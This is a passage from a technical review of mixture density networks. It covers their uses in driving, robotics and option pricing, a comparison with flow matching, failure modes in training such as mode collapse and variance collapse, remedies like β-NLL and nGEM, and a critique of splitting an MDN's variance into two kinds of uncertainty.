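The recurrent MDN did best and had the fewest parameters, about 58,000. Only its path kept the two-lobed shape without distortion, while the plain MDN's path became too noisy over time. The test shows that sampling from a density works better than feeding back averages. But it didn't include a network with a single Gaussian, so it doesn't show whether this system needed more than one component. It also didn't include a flow or diffusion model.

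### Behavior with several reasonable choices

Choi and colleagues' driving controller uses an MDN to avoid averaging different maneuvers, as do several systems that predict how road users will move. MultiPath, which researchers at Waymo published in 2019, has one component for each of a set of typical paths, such as a left turn or a stop. The designers fix these paths before training, and the network predicts how probable each one is and how the actual path will deviate from it. Because the paths are fixed, the components cannot all converge on the same behavior.

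In robot imitation, where a network learns from human demonstrations, mixtures have lost ground to diffusion models. In 2023, Chi and colleagues introduced one such model, Diffusion Policy, and compared it with a recurrent network that outputs a Gaussian mixture. In one test, a real robot had to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95 percent of attempts and the mixture network in 20 percent.

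The output distribution may account for only part of that gap, because the diffusion model predicted a series of actions at once and the mixture network predicted one at a time. Predicting actions in blocks has since become common, and flow and diffusion models are better suited to it. The robot model π0 (2024), for example, uses flow matching to generate 50 actions at a time. Such a block contains hundreds of closely dependent numbers, and it is difficult to describe their joint distribution with a few Gaussians.

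### Skewed quantities and forecasts

A mixture is also useful for a distribution with one peak and an awkward shape. Option pricing is an example. A call option on a basket of shares pays the amount by which the basket's value at a future date exceeds an agreed level s, and pays nothing if the value is lower. Its price therefore depends on the whole distribution of that value. Let the basket start at 1 and let y be the logarithm of its final value. If an MDN predicts y as a Gaussian mixture, the price has an exact formula:

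price = D Σ_k π_k [exp(μ_k + σ_k²/2) Φ(d_k + σ_k) − s Φ(d_k)], with d_k = (μ_k − log s)/σ_k

D converts future money into today's money, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Each term has the form of the Black–Scholes formula, the standard option price for a Gaussian log return, so the mixture's price is a weighted average of K such prices. One predicted density is enough to price options at every level s.

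Molla, Ware and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Pricing of Basket Options via Signature-Conditioned Mixture Density Networks*, trained an MDN with ten components to price basket options. The inputs describe interest rates, dividends, volatilities (how strongly each share fluctuates) and the correlations between shares. The training set had 20 million market scenarios, each with 30 simulated outcomes.

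The hardest cases are baskets whose shares move in opposite directions. Suppose one of two equally weighted shares doubles whenever the other halves. The basket then gains 25 percent whichever share rises, so its value is strongly skewed toward gains. The test baskets had two to four shares, with correlations as extreme as −0.997. Molla and colleagues report that the predicted densities closely matched those from direct simulation and that the price errors were small.

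Direct simulation has to start again whenever market conditions change, while the trained MDN needs only one pass through the network. But the same simulator produced both the training data and the benchmark, so the results show that the MDN is a good substitute for the simulator, not that either gives correct prices in a real market. Molla and colleagues also argue that flows and diffusion models are needlessly complicated for a one-dimensional target, though promising for several dimensions.

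A Gaussian mixture can approximate heavy tails only over a limited range, because far enough from all the means its density falls as fast as that of its widest Gaussian. An MDN may therefore fit ordinary variation well but underestimate the probability of the most extreme events.

In forecasting more broadly, MDNs are one option among many. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) surveyed probabilistic methods for data that vary over time and place in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, and ran their own comparison of representative approaches. No approach was best everywhere, and the ranking depended on whether they judged approaches by accuracy, the amount of computation required, calibration (whether events occur as often as predicted) or sharpness (how narrow the predictions are).

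### A direct comparison with flow matching

Guilhoto and colleagues make the strongest recent case for MDNs. They argue that many scientific problems have only a few distinct outcomes, low-dimensional targets and little data, and that MDNs suit such problems better than diffusion and flow models. Their experiments compare MDNs only with conditional flow matching, so the claim about diffusion models rests on theory and on the similarity between diffusion and flow matching. They trained 12 networks of each kind for every setting and compared the average NLL on test data.

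One test is a variation on Bishop's curve. The network has to predict y from x, where

x = y/2 + 0.7 sin(5y) + ε

The noise ε is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, and y is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The MDN had eight components. The researchers ran the test with a large network (five layers of 128 units) and a small one (three layers of 64).

Another test uses a quantity z that changes over time according to dz/dt = r + z². Depending on r and the starting point, z either settles at a fixed value or grows without limit, though the data set cuts it off at 10. The network receives only the starting point and predicts z at 20 moments. Because the hidden r takes one of five values, each starting point has five possible paths. The MDN had 15 components.

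This table gives the test NLL, where lower is better:

| Training examples | Curve, large: MDN | Curve, large: flow | Curve, small: MDN | Curve, small: flow | Paths: MDN | Paths: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 1.55 | 3.01 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 5.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 77.4 | 146.0 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
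| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −5.5 | −12.8 |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.04 | −10.9 | −13.5 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

The MDN has its largest leads at 50 and 100 examples, where both models are poor. Guilhoto and colleagues treat these leads as evidence that the MDN needs less data. On the curve, though, with the large network and up to 100 examples, both models had a worse NLL than a prediction that ignores x and spreads y evenly over its range, which would score log 3, or about 1.10.

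The models can also be compared with a single fixed Gaussian on the paths. All 20 values lie between about −2 and 10, so none can have a standard deviation above about 6. A fixed Gaussian with the correct mean and variance for each value would therefore have an NLL of at most about 64. At 50 and 100 examples, both models did worse than that.

Overfitting probably explains much of the gap. On the curve, training always ran for 30,000 steps, even with 50 examples. With the small network, the MDN's lead fell from 14 to about 1.5 at 50 examples and nearly vanished at 100. The results therefore show that the MDN fails less badly when the network is too large for the data. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than accurate prediction from 50 examples would be.

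With more data, the results are mixed. On the curve, flow matching was usually slightly better from 500 examples upward with the large network, while the MDN was better from 1,000 upward with the small one. On the paths, flow matching was clearly better from 200 to 2,000 examples. This is surprising because the problem looks ideal for an MDN. Each starting point has five possible paths with independent measurement noise on each value, which is almost exactly a mixture of five Gaussians with diagonal covariance. So even when the right mixture exists, an MDN may need more data than a flow to learn it.

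The MDN's most consistent wins came from simulations of a particle that falls toward one of three attracting bodies. The network receives the starting position and predicts the path at 11 moments, with ten components available. There were three versions of the problem:

| Version | MDN | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| One body, chosen at random, attracts the particle | −32.6 | −30.6 |
| All three attract it, and the starting position is noisy | −28.4 | −27.5 |
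| All three attract it, and the starting position is exact | −32.8 | −30.7 |

In each version, the MDN learned to use a separate component for each of the three bodies, although the training data did not label the bodies. A researcher could then tell from the mixing weights what determined the outcome. When chance selected the body, the weights were the same at every starting position. When the starting positions were noisy, the weight was split among components near the center, and each component's weight was close to 0 or 1 farther out. These weights can be plotted directly, whereas getting the same information from a flow model would require drawing many samples at each position and sorting them into groups.

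Separate outcomes are also awkward for flows because the map that produces them must be very steep. For two equally probable Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −5 and 5, a map from a standard Gaussian has to stretch distances at the midpoint by a factor of e^12.5, or about 270,000. A network that learns a gentler map will put too much probability in the gap. An MDN needs only two means, two standard deviations and two weights. Guilhoto and colleagues go further and argue that a smooth invertible map cannot split one Gaussian into two pieces, so it leaves a bridge of probability between them. This is too strong for the problems they tested, where Gaussian noise leaves some density between the branches. A Gaussian mixture is also positive everywhere, and a smooth map can reproduce it exactly.

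The flow models overestimated the density between the branches of the curve, even with 10,000 examples. This kind of error barely raises the average NLL. If a model wrongly puts 1 percent of its probability in an empty gap and is otherwise correct, its NLL rises by only −log(0.99), or about 0.01. This is how flow matching could score slightly better with the large network and still give too much probability to values that almost never occur. The MDN may be the better choice for a user who needs to know which outcomes are nearly impossible, despite its slightly worse score.

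Speed is a clearer advantage. An MDN gives the whole density after one pass through the network, while a flow-matching or diffusion model usually needs 20 to 100 passes to draw one sample, according to Guilhoto and colleagues. They cite an optical system that corrects for atmospheric turbulence 1,500 times a second, which leaves less than a millisecond for each prediction.

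## What goes wrong in training, and what helps?

Training may not find the right mixture even when it exists, because the NLL of a mixture is hard to minimize. Most of the known failures come from this loss, so a larger network doesn't fix them and can make some of them worse.

### Mode collapse and local minima

In mode collapse, one component covers several separate clusters of targets and the others go unused. This can occur because the NLL has local minima, where no small change to the mixture lowers the loss even though a much better mixture exists.

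Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, worked out what these minima look like in a simplified problem. (A journal version with two more authors followed in 2024.) The true distribution is a mixture of equally weighted Gaussians that lie far apart and share one known width. The fitted components have equal weights and the same width, so training only has to find their means, and it has unlimited data. At every local minimum, each fitted mean is in one of these positions:

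- near the average of several true means, covering all of their clusters alone
- near a single true mean, possibly together with other fitted means
- so far from the data that it has almost no responsibility for any target

Suppose the true means are −20, 0 and 20 and the width is 1. Training can end with fitted means at about −10, 20 and 20. The two components at 20 stay there because their responsibility for the targets around −20 and 0 is practically zero, so those targets have almost no effect on their means. The average NLL is about 33 higher than for the true mixture.

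An MDN also learns each component's width and weight, which makes the same mistake much less visible. The component at −10 can widen to a standard deviation of about 10 and take two-thirds of the weight. The gap in negative log-likelihood then shrinks from 33 to about 1.1, although the component's peak is still where there are no targets.

With only two equally weighted clusters, the simplified problem has no bad local minima. With three or more, it can have local minima that are arbitrarily worse than the best solution. The theorem doesn't cover everything an MDN learns, and Chen and Xi note that unequal weights may create further bad minima. But the minima it describes match the collapses that researchers see in practice.

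Good starting values help. Hjorth (1999), in *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, recommends sorting the training targets into K clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and starting one component at the center of each. This step doesn't use x, so the clusters it finds may not be the ones that matter at a particular input. The network's initial random weights should also be fairly large, because small ones make symmetric starting points more likely, and training can get stuck there.

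### Winner-takes-all training

In *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) used MDNs to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars would be a short time later. The MDNs frequently suffered mode collapse, even though the researchers trained the means first, then the variances, and then everything together.

One remedy starts with a network that outputs many guesses instead of a mixture. In winner-takes-all training, only the guess closest to the observed target moves toward it, so different guesses can end up at different outcomes. But one guess can get stuck between two outcomes as the closest to both, while others never move because they are never the closest. A relaxed version also moves the other guesses slightly toward every target, which gathers them in the middle and creates a false cluster there.

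These problems are unsurprising because, for a fixed input, winner-takes-all training amounts to k-means clustering. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) proves that k-means has the same kinds of bad local minima as a Gaussian mixture.

Makansi and colleagues therefore proposed an "evolving" version. At first every guess moves toward each target. The number of winners then falls in stages until only the closest guess moves, and each reduction frees some guesses that were stuck between outcomes. They compared the versions on simulated traffic, where they knew the true distribution. The table also includes dropout, which produces different guesses by switching off random parts of one network. The distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the guesses into the true distribution:

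| Source of the guesses | Distance from the true distribution | Error of the closest guess |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.25 | 41.80 |
| Winner takes all | 3.94 | 6.96 |
| Relaxed version | 2.82 | 7.94 |
| Evolving version | 1.89 | 9.84 |

Plain winner-takes-all training produced the guess closest to the truth, but its predicted distribution was the least accurate. It spreads guesses widely, so one of them is usually near the truth, but their density doesn't reflect how probable each outcome is.

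A second small network then turned 40 guesses into a mixture of four components, and a final round of training minimized the ordinary NLL. On the simulated traffic, this system reached an NLL of 8.33, compared with 9.20 for an MDN. On drone videos of a university campus, it reached 9.33, compared with 9.71 for the MDN. But a simpler network that predicted a probability for each pixel scored 9.35 on the videos, almost the same as the two-stage system.

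### Components that shrink onto one example

The NLL of a mixture also has no lower limit. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and a broad component gives one of the targets a density of 0.2. Now put the mean of a second component exactly on that target and give it a weight of 0.01. The other 99 examples lose at most 1 percent of their density, so the NLL of each rises by at most about 0.01. The density at the chosen target becomes 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.399/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks:

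| σ of the second component | Density at the target | NLL of that example | Change in the average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second component | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 10⁻² | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 40 | −3.69 | −0.043 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁵ | −12.9 | −0.135 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹³ | −31.3 | −0.319 |

From there, every tenfold reduction in σ lowers the average by another 0.023. The training loss keeps improving, but the component is useless for new data. A network with a single Gaussian can fail in the same way, because its σ depends on x and can shrink only where the mean passes through a training target.

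The exponential output, σ = exp(s), "discourages" such cases, as Hjorth put it. Bishop wrote that it avoids them, which is less accurate. The exponential keeps the loss finite for any finite s, and it slows the collapse. When a component has all the responsibility for a target that lies exactly on its mean, the gradient with respect to s is 1, however small σ is. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains that the gradient with respect to the variance grows as the variance shrinks, so a network that outputs the variance directly would collapse faster and faster.

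But the exponential doesn't give the loss a minimum. With a constant gradient of 1, every plain gradient step lowers s by the same amount, so σ keeps shrinking by the same factor. Training may break down as σ shrinks. At σ = 10⁻⁶, a target two standard deviations from the mean can produce a gradient of 2 million for that mean.

Setting a floor on σ keeps the NLL from decreasing without limit. With a floor of 0.01 and a one-dimensional target, the density can't exceed about 40, so the NLL can't fall below −3.69. A component can still center on a single example and shrink until its σ reaches the floor, so the floor should be close to the precision of the measurements. A much lower floor allows false spikes, while a much higher one blurs real detail.

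*Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) uses several safeguards to train an MDN that predicts eight components with full covariance matrices for a four-dimensional target. Training includes a hard floor and a penalty that pulls the average squared error, measured in units of the predicted covariance, toward 4, its expected value when the covariance is right. A temperature schedule also adjusts the mixing weights during the first half of training. The penalty uses training errors, so it can't detect variances that are right for the training data but too small for new data.

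Hjorth fixed all the means and widths before training, so the network learned only the weights and no component could shrink. This worked well on a version of Bishop's curve and on satellite measurements of wind over the sea, but covering a target space of more than a few dimensions takes very many fixed components.

Another option is to penalize complicated functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) analyzed this in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* for a single Gaussian with separate functions for the mean and the precision (1/σ²). They prove that the loss stays unbounded if the penalty applies to only one of the two. If only the precision is penalized, the mean can pass through every target and the precision can grow equally large everywhere. If only the mean is penalized, the precision can still grow without limit at the targets the mean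 hits.

The result depends strongly on the strengths of the two penalties. If the mean has too much freedom, it reproduces the noise, and if it has too little, it becomes flat and the model treats real patterns as noise. The change between these extremes can be abrupt, and repeated runs can give quite different results. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce the search for good penalty strengths from two dimensions to one, but their results don't cover mixtures.

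### Wide components learn slowly

The gradient for a component's mean is γ_k(μ_k − y)/σ_k². For the same responsibility and error, a component with σ = 10 has a gradient 100 times smaller than one with σ = 1. This is appropriate if the spread is real noise, because one noisy target carries little information about the mean. But a component may also be wide because training hasn't yet found the pattern, in which case dividing by σ² slows the learning that would narrow it.

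*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a single Gaussian and the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx), plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. Training on squared error found the curve in 100,000 updates, but training on the NLL still hadn't found it after 10 million.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance to match its errors. When it began to fit one part of the curve, the predicted variance there fell, so the gradients from that part grew and the fit there improved further. The badly fitted parts had less and less influence on training. In a well-fitted part, the variance is about 0.0001. Where the prediction stays flat, the variance matches the average squared error of about 0.08, so the same error counts about 800 times less.

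The remedy of Seitzer and colleagues, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β). The training program treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0, this is the ordinary NLL gradient. With β = 1, σ drops out and the mean learns as it would under squared error, while the network still learns a variance. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which divides the error by σ instead of σ². It solved the sine problem and improved accuracy on all of these tasks:

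| Task | Error: NLL | Error: β = 0.5 | Test NLL: NLL | Test NLL: β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | −7.97 | −9.28 |
| Robot moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | −18.7 | −24.7 |
| Images of digits | 0.237 | 0.151 | −2,116 | −2,220 |
| Images of clothing | 0.170 | 0.125 | −1,940 | −1,639 |
| Depth in photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 4.52 | 7.50 |

The test NLL worsened on the last two tasks, so a more accurate mean doesn't guarantee a better density. Training on squared error matched the most accurate method, within statistical error, on all 12 standard regression data sets in the study. β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on seven, and the NLL on five. A user who needs only the mean has no reason to prefer β-NLL.

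Another proposal is to have the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports much more stable training with these outputs. But in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), networks with these outputs predicted noise-free data less accurately than networks that output the mean and variance or were trained with squared error. Both experiments used a single Gaussian, so neither shows which outputs work best for a mixture.

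### Variances that are too small

Predicted variances tend to be too small even if no component collapses, because the network fits them to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data. For example, in linear regression with n examples and p parameters, the expected average squared training error is (1 − p/n) times the true noise variance. With 100 examples and 50 parameters, that is half the true noise variance.

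*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* recommends fitting the variance on examples that were not used to fit the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) supports that advice in a study of networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output. Its method, cross-fitting, fits the variance to the mean's errors on examples left out of the mean's training. β-NLL with β = 1 closed less than a tenth of the gap in test log-likelihood between standard training and cross-fitting, and its predictions were still overconfident. Cross-fitting's predictions were also overconfident when the variance was instead fitted to errors on the mean's own training examples. Slow learning and overfitted variances are therefore separate problems, and a change of loss that helps with one may do little for the other.

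Many users instead rely on early stopping, which ends training when the loss on separate validation data starts to rise. Hjorth pointed out that an MDN's means, widths and weights are unlikely to reach their best values at the same time, so any single stopping point is a compromise.

### Choosing K, and targets with many dimensions

With too few components, one of them has to cover several clusters however well training goes. Extra components can help training find all the clusters. If each of three components starts at one of three clusters at random and stays there, the chance that every cluster gets at least one is 22 percent. With six components it is 74 percent, and with nine it is 92 percent. Chen and Xi also expect bad minima to become unlikely when the mixture has many more components than the data need, though they don't prove it.

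A larger K adds outputs and components that can shrink onto single examples. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because several components may share a cluster. A practical method is to train with several values of K and choose the smallest one beyond which the validation NLL no longer clearly improves. Each value needs several random starts, because a collapsed run can make a good K look bad.

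Targets with many dimensions make collapse more likely. The log-density of a component with diagonal covariance is a sum over the dimensions, so small advantages add up. If one component's log-density is higher by 0.1 in each of 784 dimensions, its density is about e^78 times as high. It then gets almost all the responsibility, and the other components receive almost no gradient. A component that starts slightly closer to most of the data can therefore dominate on nearly every example before the others have learned anything.

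### Natural-gradient expectation maximization

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues (a different team from Chen and Xi) proposed natural-gradient expectation maximization (nGEM), which combines two older ideas, as a remedy for both slow learning and mode collapse.

Expectation maximization is the classic way to fit a Gaussian mixture without a network. It computes the responsibilities, refits each component to the targets using those responsibilities as fixed weights, and repeats. El-Laham and colleagues use it to train an ensemble. In an MDN, the refitting has no exact solution because the components depend on the network's parameters. A program can take one gradient step instead, but Chen and colleagues show that this is identical to an ordinary gradient step on the NLL.

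The change comes from the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step accounts for how far a parameter moves but not for how much the distribution changes as a result. Moving a mean by 1 barely alters a Gaussian with σ = 10 but completely changes one with σ = 0.1. The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to the parameter.

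The Fisher information of a whole mixture has no simple formula, because every parameter interacts with all the others. Chen and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information that would apply if the data also recorded which component produced each target. This matrix splits into a separate block for each component and one for the weights. For the mean of component k, the Fisher information is π_k/σ_k², and for the logarithm of its standard deviation it is 2π_k. One training step then works as follows:

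1. The network computes the mixture for each training example.
2. The program computes the responsibilities and holds them fixed.
3. It computes the ordinary gradients for the means, widths and weights.
4. It divides them by the Fisher information.
5. It passes the results back through the network and updates θ as usual.

In the notation used here, the rescaled gradients are:

raw weight: 1 − γ_k/π_k

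mean: (γ_k/π_k)(μ_k − y)

log standard deviation: (γ_k/2π_k)(1 − (y − μ_k)²/σ_k²)

The division by σ_k² has disappeared from the gradient for the mean. With K = 1, the method is the same as β-NLL with β = 1, up to constant factors. For the two-component example with an observed target of 1.5, the gradients change like this:

| | Component 1: ordinary | Component 1: nGEM | Component 2: ordinary | Component 2: nGEM |
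|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.55 | −1.37 |
| Mean | −0.13 | −0.21 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Log standard deviation | −0.27 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for component 2's mean was about 15 times as large as the gradient for component 1's, and is now between five and six times as large.

nGEM enlarges the gradients of wide components, such as one that covers several clusters. This can move training out of flat regions faster. It also amplifies the random variation between batches, which may push a wide component out of a shallow minimum. Chen and colleagues argue that the larger gradients mean nGEM can escape collapsed solutions, but this is only partly right, because nGEM has the same local minima as ordinary training. If the average gradient at every input is exactly zero, rescaling leaves it at zero.

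In the simplest test, training fitted a two-component mixture directly, without a network, to 200 points drawn from two separate Gaussians in the plane. At a learning rate of 0.01, nGEM converged in about 500 steps and ordinary training took over 5,000. At 0.1, ordinary training collapsed onto one component. The tenfold difference in speed comes from using the same learning rate for both methods, even though nGEM rescales every step. Tuning the rate separately for each would be a fairer comparison.

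In another test, y followed one of two mirror-image sine waves with equal probability, and a network had to predict the mixture from x. Chen and colleagues measured collapse by the entropy of the weights, −Σ_k π_k log π_k. It is 0 if one component has all the weight and 0.693 if two share it equally. These are averages over five runs:

| Learning rate | nGEM | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.416 |
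| 0.0001 | 0.693 | 0.555 |
| 0.00001 | 0.693 | 0.413 |

The averages for ordinary training probably combine complete successes and complete failures. If three, four and three runs out of each five had ended with equal weights and the rest with a single component, the averages would be 0.416, 0.555 and 0.416. Both these averages and the variation between runs would match the reported figures. On this reading, ordinary training succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, so a user could often avoid collapse by training several times and keeping the best result.

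Equal weights alone don't show that training succeeded, because two identical components would also have an entropy of 0.693. But Chen and colleagues show one nGEM run in which each component follows its own wave.

They also trained networks to produce a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit from its label. With ten components, the average NLL was −1,601 for nGEM and −1,470 for ordinary training, though the results varied by almost 150 between runs. The weight entropy was 0.688 for nGEM, about what two equally weighted components would give. So nGEM reduced the collapse, but most of the ten components still had little weight.

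The last comparison used three standard data sets and four optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. The data sets concern the movement of a robot arm (8,192 examples), the energy efficiency of buildings (768) and house prices in Boston (506). This table gives the test NLL for mixtures with three components:

| Optimizer | Robot arm: nGEM | Robot arm: ordinary | Energy: nGEM | Energy: ordinary | Housing: nGEM | Housing: ordinary |
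|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −1.73 | −1.67 | −3.29 | −3.09 | −0.39 | −0.67 |
| KFAC | −0.69 | −1.64 | −0.43 | −0.96 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Muon | −1.84 | −1.80 | −3.19 | −2.68 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Soap | −1.96 | −1.93 | −4.18 | −3.99 | −0.48 | −0.79 |

nGEM was better in seven of the 12 comparisons and worse in five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the poor results on housing and attribute them to overfitting. But their summary, that nGEM has the better likelihood everywhere except on housing, leaves out KFAC, with which it did much worse on the robot arm and energy data. KFAC already rescales gradients by an approximate Fisher information for the network's own parameters, so the two corrections may interfere with each other. On the robot arm, the gains with the other optimizers were no larger than the variation between runs.

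The summary also says that nGEM has lower prediction errors on every task. This holds in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is again KFAC on the robot arm, where the error is 0.065 for nGEM and 0.031 for ordinary training. The measure favors mixtures because it compares the target with the closest component mean, which a user can't pick out without already knowing the target.

nGEM adds almost no computing time, about 9.4 seconds for 10,000 updates compared with 9.3, but Chen and colleagues derived it only for diagonal covariance matrices. It also doesn't stop a component from shrinking onto one example. When the target lies exactly on the component's mean, the rescaled gradient for the log standard deviation is still positive, so σ keeps falling. An MDN trained with nGEM still needs a variance floor and validation data, especially when the data set is as small as the housing one.

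## Can the variance of one network's mixture be split into the two kinds of uncertainty?

In 2017 Choi and colleagues proposed that an MDN's variance splits into the two kinds of uncertainty, with the variance within components being aleatoric and the variance between components being epistemic. One of their own experiments contradicts this interpretation. The between-component variance can still help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it does so unreliably.

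### The case for the split

The proposal was partly meant to make uncertainty estimates faster. A car steered by a neural network needs to detect within a fraction of a second that the network's output is untrustworthy. Kendall and Gal had recently measured both kinds of uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with dropout and counts the disagreement between runs as epistemic uncertainty. An MDN produces several means in a single run. Choi and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds for their method and 1,209 for 50 dropout runs, a factor of about 25, although their text gives 21.

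Their argument starts by splitting the expected squared error into the variance of the noise and the squared distance between the prediction and the true function f(x). The noise is aleatoric, and the distance is epistemic because more data would shrink it. The variance of a mixture is also a sum of two terms, one within components and one between them. Each component's variance describes noise around its mean, so they treat the within-component term as aleatoric and the between-component term as epistemic.

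This derivation is weak because it relies on two sums having the same form, even though their terms measure different things. The epistemic term in the regression formula measures how far the prediction is from the true function, while the between-component variance measures only how far the network's means are from each other. The derivation also assumes that each input has one correct value f(x), which is false for the problems that MDNs were invented to solve.

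A better argument for the split is an analogy with deep ensembles, where users take the average of the networks' variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their means as epistemic. The same arithmetic works for an MDN if each component is treated as one network. *Where to Measure* (Eksen, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2025) describes each component as a "local hypothesis". These hypotheses should be similar where the data determine the answer, and may differ where data are missing.

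### Three synthetic tests

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on a function of two inputs, each between −6 and 6:

f(x) = 5 cos(π‖x‖/4) exp(−π‖x‖/20)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, so the function has a peak of height 5 in the middle and circular ripples around it. The MDN had two hidden layers of 256 units and ten components. There were three versions of the training data:

- **Missing data:** one quarter of the input square contained no examples.
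- **Heavy noise:** the targets in that quarter had added noise, spread evenly between −2 and 2.
- **Mixed functions:** some targets came from f(x) and others from −f(x), with no noise.

The researchers mapped the two variances over the input square and summarized the maps as follows:

| Test | Within-component variance | Between-component variance |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | High | High |
| Heavy noise | High | High or low |
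| Mixed functions | Low | High |

The missing-data test is the best evidence for the proposal. Both variances rose in the empty quarter, and the between-component variance marked it more clearly. The dropout method, with 50 runs of a network of the same size, barely detected the gap. However, the researchers tried only one dropout rate and did not include an ensemble.

The table does not cleanly separate missing data from noise. In the noisy quarter, the between-component variance was high in some places and low in others, so at some inputs both variances were high, as they were where data were missing. A person looking at the whole map could notice the patchiness, but a controller has to evaluate one input at a time.

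Choi and colleagues attribute the low values to the presence of data, which reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the high values also need an explanation. Noise spread evenly between −2 and 2 has a variance of 1.33. If the mixture fits this noise with a single wide Gaussian, all 1.33 is variance within components. If it uses two narrower Gaussians with means of −1 and 1, one for each half of the range, 0.33 is within components and 1 is between them. The same noise can therefore be counted entirely as one kind of uncertainty or mostly as the other.

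### Two functions and plenty of data

The mixed-functions test is a counterexample to the proposed interpretation. At the center of the square, f(x) is 5 and −f(x) is −5. If half the examples come from each function, a perfect MDN has two equally weighted components there, each with almost no variance. The between-component variance is 25 however many examples the researchers add. They define uncertainty that more data cannot reduce as aleatoric, but their method labels all of this variance epistemic.

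They say the values are high because the data are harder to fit where the two functions are far apart. But they also report that the MDN modeled both functions accurately. The network has learned everything the data contain, and the only thing it cannot predict is which function will produce the next target.

In their own steering example, a choice between left and right means high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. They designed the mixed-functions test to imitate this choice, but the MDN also produced the opposite pattern here, with a low "aleatoric" and a high "epistemic" value. In the steering example, that combination could indicate a lack of training data, but in their table it appears only in the mixed-functions test, where no data are missing.

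### The driving test

The practical test used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on US Highway 101. Choi and colleagues placed a simulated car among the recorded vehicles and had it drive one section of the road at 90 kilometers per hour. The network set the car's heading based on seven numbers: the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in three lanes, and the car's position in its own lane. A program generated the training demonstrations, and the researchers discarded those that ended in a collision.

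Two of the controllers handed over to a cautious rule-based controller when a variance was high. One used the between-component variance and the other the within-component variance. The researchers ran the test in full traffic and again with some of the cars removed. Leaving the road counted as a collision:

| Controller | Collisions, full traffic | Collisions, fewer cars | Seconds, full traffic | Lane changes, full traffic |
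|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN, switching on between-component variance | 0% | 0% | 15.8 | 1.62 |
| MDN, switching on within-component variance | 0% | 1.16% | 17.5 | 0.09 |
| MDN without a variance switch | 7.55% | 3.49% | 16.4 | 1.67 |
| Network with a single Gaussian | 15.09% | 25.58% | 17.2 | 1.38 |
| Network trained on squared error | 28.30% | 41.86% | 17.4 | 2.05 |
| Rule-based controller alone | 0% | 1.16% | 18.5 | 0 |

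The percentages are consistent with 53 runs in full traffic and 86 with fewer cars. If those counts are right, the MDN without a variance switch had seven collisions in 139 runs, and the one with a switch based on between-component variance had none. If the switch made no difference and the runs were independent, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the switch probably made the car safer.

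That doesn't show that it detected ignorance. Using within-component variance to decide when to switch to the rule-based controller led to one collision in 139 runs, which is too small a difference to favor either signal. The rule-based controller also had one collision when it drove alone, so any signal that triggers the switch often enough will look safe.

The between-component switch did better at keeping the car moving. The car finished faster and changed lanes about as often as it did using the MDN without a switch, while the within-component switch made it almost as cautious as the rule-based controller. Choi and colleagues conclude that the within-component variance captures noise instead of ignorance. But the amount of caution also depends on the threshold for switching, which they tuned by hand for the between-component variance. A higher threshold for the within-component variance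 might have given a similar balance. The two versions may also have had different distance limits. Every learned controller handed over when the car ahead was too close, but the limit was 1.5 meters for the between-component version and 2.5 meters for "other methods".

The test also can't show why the between-component variance was high. The training data may have contained no similar traffic situation, or several good ways through one. Handing over to a cautious controller avoids a collision in both cases.

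### The between-component variance as an alarm

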